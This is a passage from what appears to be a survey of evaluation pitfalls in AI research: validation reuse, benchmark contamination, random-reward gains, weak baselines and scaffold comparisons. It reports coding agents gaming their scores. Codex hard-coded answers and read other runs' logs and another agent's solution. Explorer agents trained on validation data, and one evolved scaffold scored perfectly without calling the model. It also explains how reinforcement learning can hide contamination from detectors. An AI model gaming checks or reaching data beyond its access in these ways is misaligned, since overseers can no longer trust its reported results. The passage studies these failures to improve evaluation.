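The gaps between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, inside the margins in every case. The margins are narrow enough to confirm that the final models were better than the early ones, but too wide to confirm a 1-point gain from a single edit, even with thousands of examples. The margins are also calculated on the assumption that the agent learned about the validation data only through the one-bit answers, which would be untrue if its pretraining text had included that data.

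### When the agent can see the answers

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels, told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, and on several tasks shrank the validation set or corrupted some labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200. Of 102 records that the explorers set under these conditions, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the held-out score.

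The agents did this by training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned on it at the end, and others mixed it into the training set. A reproducer without the validation data can't copy this, so its score followed the explorer's held-out score. The team flagged a model whenever a reproducer with a 128-token prompt scored more than 5% below the explorer. This caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

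This is a good result for detecting blatant cheating, but it is weaker evidence about the milder overfitting that might build up over hundreds of honest edits, which the team did not try to produce. An alarm set at 5% would miss a prompt that scores 2 points better on the validation tasks than on new ones.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) accidentally ran a version of this experiment in work on an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, they had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write a program that reads an error-prone transcript, identifies the verses recited and divides the words among them. The agents could make up to 30 edits in an hour, keeping those that improved the score on 258 recordings. The score was a sum of error rates, with 2.0 for a program that did nothing and roughly 0 for a perfect one. There was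 no held-out set, and after each run the scoring script printed the correct verse numbers for every recording the program got wrong.

Across three runs each, Claude Code finished with errors between 0.062 and 0.088, and Codex with errors between 0.005 and 0.010. Both used much the same method, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 edits, when Claude Code stopped. Codex continued, and its final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. One of the Codex programs looked up a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer.

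The team then repeated the experiment with four changes. They held out 107 recordings, told both agents so, stopped printing the right answers, and isolated the runs from one another. None of the new programs contained hard-coded verse numbers. Because the team made all four changes at once, the study can't separate their effects. Announcing the held-out set may have helped, but an agent that never sees the right answers also has little to memorize.

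Codex still tuned heavily to the recordings used in the loop, and in two of its three runs the error was about 0.008 on those recordings and about 0.08 on held-out ones. The extra tuning was mostly wasted but did no visible harm. Codex averaged an error of 0.085 on held-out recordings at identifying verses and dividing the words, against 0.121 for Claude Code. One Codex run did much worse overall because the test had only two recordings that weren't recitation, and accepting one of them added 0.5 to the run's error.

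The study also shows that information can reach an agent by routes other than the score. In an early attempt at the second experiment, a Codex run used shared version-control data to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. The team discarded that run. The description-length bound would not have covered this leak, because it counts only the bits that pass through the permitted feedback.

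### Validation and test scores of research agents

Agents that see only validation scores usually keep most of their gains on held-out tests. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) ran six research agents, including Karpathy's *autoresearch*, on 18 machine-learning tasks built from public research code. The agents all used the same language model and had 100 experiments in each of the 324 runs. After each run, the evaluation software scored the version with the best validation score once on a held-out test.

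The study measures improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. Average test improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193 across the agents, and the average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. The gap was between 13% and 30% of the gain, depending on the agent. *Autoresearch*, which keeps every edit that beats the record, had a gap of 0.033, in the middle of the range. These figures measure overfitting imperfectly. The gap is an absolute difference, so it includes runs where the test score was better than expected. Any result below the baseline also counts as zero, which hides some of the worst failures.

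On MLE-bench, agents often fail to submit their best solution, and earlier researchers found that scores could fall as a search went on. They attributed the fall to overfitting, but in *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise. Agents in the earlier systems chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a solution could look good because it was tested on an easy split or because its evaluation code had a bug.

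The team, mostly at Meta, compared that arrangement with one in which every solution was scored on the same hidden 10% of the labeled data. They used another hidden 10% to choose the final submission. The table shows the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors on 30 Kaggle contests.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |
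| Same hidden data for every solution | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The fixed evaluation changed several things at once, but one comparison isolates the effect of reuse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also picked the final submission using the data that had guided the search, and the results were almost as good as with data kept out of the search. The results kept improving throughout the 72 hours, which would be surprising if the agents were overfitting to the search data. After 24 hours, the chosen submissions were about 4 percentile points below the best available. The team warns that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

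### When reuse does harm

Repeated testing is most likely to do harm when the validation set is small. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured this harm in searches over hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that are chosen before training. Overtuning occurs when the setting with the best validation score does worse on test data than a setting that had the best validation score earlier in the same search. They reanalyzed seven published collections of searches and divided each drop in test performance by the largest test improvement achieved by any setting that had the best validation score at some point in the search.

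About 60% of searches showed no overtuning. In 10%, the loss exceeded the whole improvement, so the developer would have done better to keep the first setting tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches that improved test performance by less than 0.001, where the ratio is unreliable. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

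In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeatedly dividing the data into different training and validation sets also lowered the odds. Longer searches raised them, but the effect leveled off.

Most of these searches picked settings at random, so their overtuning comes from chance selection, not from adapting to earlier scores. Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two versions of Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next setting. The two versions raised the odds of overtuning by 9% and 21%, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. One version also chose settings that did significantly better on test data. In this comparison, learning from earlier scores helped the search more than it hurt, which would be surprising if adaptation were the main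 danger.

Small benchmarks are the weak point in language-model research. The reassuring results for agents under one-bit feedback came from validation sets of 5,000 examples or more. With the same budget of 50 submissions and seven records, the basic formula allows a gap of up to 15 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and up to 61 points on a 30-problem math contest. Those are worst cases, and the Kaggle results suggest that actual gaps are usually much smaller. But the formula can't confirm that gains of 1 to 3 points on such tests are real.

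A second weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can read the tasks. Someone who studies the failures and writes a prompt line for each is closer to the Codex runs that copied verse numbers than to a Kaggle contestant who sees only a score. The compression experiments suggest checking whether a change can be described briefly without mentioning particular tasks. Shortening an agent's instructions, as the loop in *TDAD* did, passes this check because a developer can describe it to a colleague in a sentence, and the colleague could try it on other software. If the description has to mention particular tasks, the gain is probably limited to those tasks.

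## Test answers in the training data

The limits on overfitting described so far hold only if a search learns about the test solely through its scores. But a language model's training data may already contain test questions, answers or close copies of either, which is called contamination. Most benchmarks are public, and SWE-bench takes even its answers from public code. Developers pretrain models on text from across the web, including repositories that store benchmark problems next to their solutions.

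Post-training data can also contain test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3. In the reinforcement learning examples, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The Olmo team had filtered its data for overlaps with benchmarks but missed these copies, and has since fixed the error.

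Training data can contain verbatim copies, paraphrases or near relatives of test questions. A near relative changes the setting or details but needs the same method, so a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. Spiesberger and colleagues call paraphrases and near relatives semantic duplicates, and they call training on them soft contamination.

Memorizing test answers produces a false positive, because it helps only on the questions the model has seen. Training on similar questions can produce proxy overfitting, because the model may improve on all questions of that type, including new ones, but on nothing else.

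Contamination raises the baseline score too, so it doesn't automatically make a new method look better. If a model has memorized 100 answers and gives them every time, the baseline score already includes them. But if the model has memorized answers that it doesn't reliably produce, any training that makes it more consistent can raise the score, even if it teaches the model nothing.

### Gains from random rewards

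In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced that check with signals that carry little or no information about the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 math problems. Rewarding attempts at random raised the score by 21.4 points, rewarding the expected format raised it by 13.8, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain.

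The training algorithm was GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative advantage. If the rewards are coin flips, each answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so these changes should cancel out over many answers.

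The pushes on a token's probability don't cancel completely, because GRPO limits how far one update can move it. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. When ρ is outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further out and keeps those that bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives two examples with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can leave its range, 0.4 to 0.6, at either end, so the corrections balance. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has a range from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, this token can leave only at the bottom, where the remaining push is upward.

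By this argument, random rewards mainly strengthen tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.83. Shao's team also attributes the gains to clipping, which amplifies behaviors the model acquired in pretraining, but the two teams disagree about which behaviors.

Shao's team identifies the habit as code reasoning, in which the model writes a program as part of its solution without running it. They report that Qwen2.5-Math did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with useless rewards. Team member Nathan Lambert adds in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the frequency of code reasoning rose and fell with accuracy during training. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which the team attributes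 to the lack of a comparable habit to amplify.

### Finishing a question from its first half

Wu and colleagues think the model was recalling answers. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The table shows how often each model completed the problem exactly.

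| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench existed, and its completion rate falls to zero on both. The models also couldn't complete the Minerva Math problems, which date from 2022, so an old public test hasn't necessarily leaked. The completion rate also depends on how much of the question the model is given. Given 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama both completed 5% of the problems exactly, probably because the last few words of a math problem are often easy to guess.

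This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing back the memorized answers. To test this, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen could not have seen, so they wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that produces arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems.

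Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on the 5-step problems mostly vanished on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and withholding reward from right ones made performance collapse.

Besides being new, the arithmetic problems are of a different kind from those in MATH-500, which might be why random rewards failed on them. They have no words to interpret, and their answers run to many decimal places, so the team had to reward closeness to the right answer. Competition problems written after Qwen2.5's release would have made a closer comparison.

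Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500 the overlap was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones, while on the arithmetic problems it was between 0.19 and 0.28. They took the high overlap on MATH-500 as evidence of recall, arguing that a model that had switched to a new way of reasoning would have changed its wording more. But word problems have standard phrasing that random arithmetic lacks, so some of the difference would appear without any memorization.

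The two explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues found working Python code in some of Qwen's answers to truncated questions, and they suspect that the training data included published solutions to the benchmark. If those solutions contained code, a model that recalled them more often would also use code reasoning more often. The chat template complicates both explanations. Wu and colleagues found that it lowers the untrained model's score, so some of the gain from training may only recover that loss. A direct test would check whether the gains from random rewards are concentrated on problems that the model can complete from a truncated question.

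*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, but it counts as leaked every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to use code more often would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this definition assumes the conclusion, and the paper doesn't settle whether the improvement came from leaked answers.

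Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject parts of both explanations. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal under random rewards. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. This conflicts with Wu's results, in which random rewards did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the original gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and find that random rewards can reduce accuracy. It is therefore unresolved whether random rewards help models that haven't seen the test.

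Whichever explanation is right, training that carried no information about the answers added 21 points, so almost any post-training method would look good compared with the untrained model on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues list several 2025 methods with large reported gains on Qwen2.5, including some that train on a handful of examples or reward the model for being confident. They note that such methods fail to carry over to Llama or OLMo.

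A run with coin-flip rewards could serve as a placebo. In Shao's experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points over the untrained model, but by only 7.7 points over random rewards. The placebo needs as much training as the method under test. If runs vary by 5 points, as *What Broke & Why* measured, detecting a 7.7-point difference takes about seven runs with each kind of reward, by the standard formula. As another check, Shao's and Wu's teams both recommend repeating the experiment on a different model family.

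### Paraphrases and near relatives

Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings. A common filter removes any training document that shares 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues tested such filters on semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. The most effective filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the duplicates for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

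The team searched for duplicates with a model that converts text into vectors, placing passages with similar meanings close together. They processed all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test question, a language model judged up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

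The team considers these figures lower bounds, because it searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. False positives, however, inflate the figures. With 500 candidates per problem, an error rate of 0.3% per candidate would give three quarters of the problems a "duplicate" even if no real ones existed. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs to reduce such errors. The finding that 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match is more reliable, since checking one candidate per problem leaves much less room for error.

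Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates raise accuracy. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of each benchmark, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Benchmark | Training data | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
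|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Rewritten problems | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Rewritten problems | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mostly improved the model on those same problems. On MuSR, the model improved just as much on problems it hadn't trained on as on those it had, but it barely changed on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. A developer who held out half of MuSR would have seen a 21-point gain on that half and concluded that the model now reasoned better.

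The evidence that the gain on MuSR does not extend to other tasks is weak, because Olmo 3 scores 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%. When a model scores that close to chance, a modest improvement in reasoning may not change its score. The comparison benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which are hardly related to it. The one for MBPP is HumanEval, another set of Python problems, and training on rewritten MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by even more than the MBPP score. Practice on small Python exercises might simply be a good way to learn to write small Python programs. Soft contamination is hard to separate from ordinary teaching, and the only visible difference is how far the improvement generalizes.

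These experiments used high contamination rates, so the team also tried to estimate the effect at a realistic rate, which was about 4 semantic duplicates of any given MBPP question per 10,000 training examples. The team mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and trained three models. Accuracy on the other 125 problems was higher than for models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for both Olmo 3 7B and the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

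The effect may be smaller in real training. Olmo 3's post-training data contains no duplicates of MuSR, so the duplication rate comes from a benchmark of easy Python exercises, which are far more common on the web than long story puzzles like MuSR's. Adding four duplicates for each of 125 problems also makes MuSR material 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions were indistinguishable on the other 125 problems.

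### How reinforcement learning hides contamination

Outsiders can search Olmo 3's training data because the Allen Institute for AI publishes it. For most models they have only the model itself, so they look for signs in its behavior that it has trained on the test questions. A model usually gives a higher probability to its answers on questions it has trained on. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tests ten detection methods, most of which use this idea or a variation of it.

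The team deliberately contaminated models by splitting each of six benchmarks at random and adding one half to the fine-tuning data, along with worked answers from a stronger model. They then checked whether each detector gave higher scores to the questions the model had seen than to the held-out questions. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen question from the training half scores higher than a randomly chosen question from the other half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

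Contamination raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. The team then continued training the contaminated model with GRPO on problems outside the benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC of three detectors as this training went on.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 110 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, relative to a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 71.8% |
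| Probability of the answer | 75.5% | 61.3% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| Completing a truncated question | 52.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 52.6% |

The contaminated model retained what it had learned from the test questions. After 64 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model given the same reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had raised the contaminated model's confidence on unfamiliar questions, so confidence no longer distinguished them from the familiar ones.

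Detection gets worse because of the same clipping rule that makes random rewards push training in a consistent direction. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping from GRPO, the AUROC of the answer-probability detector stayed at 73.3%, close to where it started. Detection also held up under another algorithm, which trains only on correct answers, until they added clipping. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models include clipping, so ordinary post-training could unintentionally remove the evidence of contamination.

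Scores didn't rise in these short runs. In a longer one, Wang and colleagues trained a contaminated 3-billion-weight Qwen model for 280 steps. Its average score on the six benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 31.7%, while the best detector's AUROC fell from 91.5% to near chance. But the 91.5% averages only AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where the detector worked best. Over all six benchmarks, its AUROC started at 73.3%.

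Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned them on half of the benchmark questions with worked answers. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, while the strongest detector reached an average AUROC of only 52% to 66%, depending on the model. The models also became more confident on the half they hadn't seen, as expected if they had learned to handle that type of question. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same pattern on MuSR, and a detector that looks for memorized items can't identify it.

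Contamination was easier to detect on questions that need little reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the answer-probability detector still had an AUROC of 88.7% on questions about law, history, health and similar subjects from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Wang and colleagues show that a developer could easily hide contamination, but they simulated the cheating themselves and present no evidence that any company has done it.

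### Choosing a test the model hasn't seen

Asking Qwen2.5 to complete truncated benchmark questions revealed that it was contaminated, but in Wang's experiments the same test detected contamination little better than guessing, even before reinforcement learning. The difference is probably due to how the questions entered the training data. A web page that contains a benchmark trains the model to predict both the questions and the answers, whereas the fine-tuning in Wang's experiments trained it to predict only the answers. A high completion rate is therefore strong evidence of contamination if a comparison model does much worse. When a model's post-training data is secret, a low rate is only weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

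A date split tests a model on questions written after its training data was collected, which avoids having to detect contamination. Comparing scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 takes little effort, but each has only 30 problems, too few for a precise score. The two contests may also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the newer one could reflect harder problems instead of contamination on the older one. Testing a second model that wasn't trained on either contest helps to separate these explanations. A date split also stops working for newer models. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include it along with many published solutions.

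A generator such as RandomCalculation can produce new problems for every run, and enough of them to avoid small samples. With 1,000 problems, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. But problems that a program can generate and grade tend to be narrow, and success at long arithmetic may not predict success on proofs or word problems. If a developer trains on the generator's output, the model can also learn the type of problem, as Olmo 3 did with MuSR.

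The owner of a private test keeps its questions and answers off the web, so verbatim copies are unlikely to reach the pretraining data, but similar questions may already be there. To test a closed model, the owner must send the questions to the developer's servers, so the test stays private only if the developer doesn't keep or train on them. Outside researchers also can't check a private test for wrong answers.

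Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that continuously add new questions or draw them from a growing pool, so that models can't gain by memorizing answers. This wouldn't prevent shallow generalization, since their own models improved as much on unseen MuSR problems as on the ones they had trained on. To detect shallow generalization, they recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. In a fast loop, this requires one more evaluation per accepted change and no additional training. If the score rises on MuSR but stays flat on comparable story problems from another source, the developer has probably improved the model only at MuSR.

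## Weak baselines and unequal budgets in post-training and scaffolding

A new method can appear better only because the baseline scores lower than it should. The baseline may have run with untuned settings, in a prompt format it wasn't trained on, or with fewer attempts and tokens. Rerunning the comparison with new seeds or uncontaminated questions doesn't reveal the problem, because the baseline has the same disadvantage each time. To detect it, the developer has to give the baseline the same tuning effort, attempts and tokens as the new method, and a prompt format that suits it.

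### Tuning one side of the comparison

Developers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. If they copy its recipe from a paper and run it once, they are using settings its makers chose for a different model and different data.

In the winner's-curse example, the best of 100 variants led by 3.9 points, of which 1.6 were real. Suppose those were variants of method A, and the developer compared the winner with a single variant of an equally good method B. Rerunning with new seeds would remove the luck but not the 1.6 points. A paper would credit those points to method A, but they come from tuning, and trying 100 variants of B would have gained about as much.

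A fair comparison tunes the baseline as much as the new method, but this doubles the tuning compute. A developer without enough compute for that can leave both methods untuned, or at least report how many variants of each they tried.

### A prompt format the baseline never learned

A chat template marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. Developers teach it during post-training, so a base model, which has only been pretrained, hasn't learned it. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 with and without the official template. In each format, they scored both a single answer built from the most probable tokens and the average of 16 sampled answers. The template sharply lowered the accuracy of both base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

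When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from that lowered starting point, but most of the gain only brought it back to what the model had scored without the template before this training. Measuring from the lowered starting point therefore makes the improvement in mathematics look much larger than it was. The instruction-tuned version, which could already use the template, gained little from the same training.

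The template doesn't explain all the gains. Wu and colleagues note that random rewards still raised the base model's accuracy, which they attribute to contamination. Learning the template is useful to anyone who wants a chat model, but it isn't evidence of the better reasoning that such papers usually claim.

Checking for this weakness takes little compute because the baseline needs no training. Testing both formats both ways requires 34 answers per problem, or 17,000 for all of MATH-500. Using the best of the four scores as the baseline slightly favors it, which makes the new method's gain look smaller.

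### Five attempts against one

Scaffold developers can also raise a score by using more compute on each task. In a hypothetical example, an agent always solves 250 of 500 benchmark tasks, never solves 150, and has an even chance on the other 100. With one attempt per task, it solves 300 on average. Its developer builds a scaffold in which the model writes a patch, criticizes and rewrites it until there are five versions, and then picks one to submit.

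The scaffold starts each version of a patch from the last one, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it produces at least one correct patch on 75 of the 100 tasks that the plain agent solves half the time. Five independent attempts by the plain agent would produce at least one on about 97, since the chance that all five fail is 1 in 32. Suppose also that the model picks a correct patch 80% of the time when there is one.

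| Method | Toss-ups with a correct patch | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50 | 300 | 60.0% |
| Scaffold with four rewrites | 75 | 310 | 62.0% |
| Five independent attempts | 97 | 328 | 65.6% |

The scaffold beats a single attempt by 2 points but loses to plain resampling by 3.6. Both use about five times as much computation as a single attempt, which would cost roughly $3,600 to $4,700 per pass on SWE-bench Verified. The gain from resampling depends entirely on how well the model picks among its five patches, since picking at random would bring it back to 60%.

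Real agents get stuck in this way. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests whether models can write fast routines for GPUs and other processors. On one group of tasks, a fixed loop that fed error messages back to the model succeeded 24% of the time, against 28% for independent attempts. On tasks where both methods failed, the loop's successive programs were 88% similar to one another, compared with 36% for the independent ones. But Claude Code, which decides for itself how to debug, reached 87% over all the tasks, 27 points above the fixed loop. The two setups differ in several other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

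### Scaffold searches on an equal budget

In harness evolution, an agent reads the records of earlier attempts, rewrites the scaffold, tests it and repeats. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with plain resampling on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method started from the same minimal scaffold and had a budget of five rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models with two runs each. In the last column, the methods used the tasks' own tests to guide the work and to pick the best of five attempts.

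| Method | No access to tests | Best of five, picked by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five successive revisions of the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold evolved over all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved about 68% of tasks in both settings, so without tests the evolved scaffold didn't beat it. With tests, a single attempt with the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, a gain of about 2 points, which is small for 89 tasks and two runs per model. Almost all of the rise to 79% came from choosing among five attempts.

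This comparison leaves out the best argument for evolving a scaffold, which is that the developer only has to run the search once. Resampling uses five times the budget of a single attempt on every future task, while a better scaffold would help on those tasks with only one attempt. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, chose among them using 10 more, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a true gain of a few points, but it gives no evidence that the search would be worthwhile.

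### What remains after matching compute

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split scaffold gains into parts by testing two additional systems. One was the original scaffold with its computation raised to match the evolved one, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. The other was the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts switched off. If S is the score on the tasks used in the search, then

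extra compute = S(original, scaled up) − S(original)

overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts off)

remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts off) − S(original, scaled up)

The team tried 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 produced a statistically significant gain. Three parts make up the whole gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and extra compute for 14%.

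Compute's share of the gains averaged 14% but varied widely by benchmark. On CREATE, which asks for varied, creative answers and gives higher scores to larger pools of good ones, compute accounted for 49%, 75% and 100% of three gains. In the last case, the original scaffold, scaled up, beat the evolved one. On two other benchmarks, most of the gain was overfitting. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions used for the search, the right choice was the statement that a stronger result could be proven than the one in the other correct option. All three search methods learned to pick that kind of option. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one search produced a 503-line program that scored 100% without calling the language model.

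Results were better on SWE-bench Verified, where the remainder made up between 54% and 100% of each of the five significant gains. But Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit on general improvement. For two models, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, yet the evolved scaffolds did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. The significance test also didn't correct for the winner's curse, because it was run on the scaffold that the search had already selected as best.

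More attempts can also change which system looks better. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, measured the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. On LawBench, where models predict criminal charges, an optimized scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points with one attempt but by only 3 with 64. With one attempt, the scaffolded model led the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points. The larger model caught up at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. The scaffold mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. That still helps if a user can make only one attempt or can't tell which of 64 answers is right.

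A better scaffold can solve some tasks that the baseline would fail however many attempts it got. To answer one question in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the model had to find the article on film producer George Litto. The original scaffold used the question as its second search query and missed the article in all 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

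### Simple agents against elaborate ones

Comparing agents at equal cost is easier when a benchmark publishes cost alongside accuracy, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does. If one agent solves 40% of tasks for $10 and another solves 60% for $30, a developer can send half the tasks to each and expect to solve 50% for $20. A new scaffold that costs $20 is therefore an improvement only if it solves more than 50%. Extra spending often doesn't raise accuracy. In 21 of the leaderboard's 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. *Mingbird* (2026) credits an earlier paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, with the argument that evaluations of scaffolds should control for cost.

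The simplest scaffolds do surprisingly well. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that Agentless, a deliberately narrow system for fixing software, can outperform more autonomous agents. Another survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, reached 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenHands, a full-featured framework, reached 77.6% with a model of the same generation. The difference is 4 tasks out of 500, less than the typical variation between runs of the same coding agent.

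Model developers' own coding agents don't always outperform other scaffolds either. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) ran four coding agents on the same model and graded their scientific analyses. The scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and the differences weren't statistically reliable.

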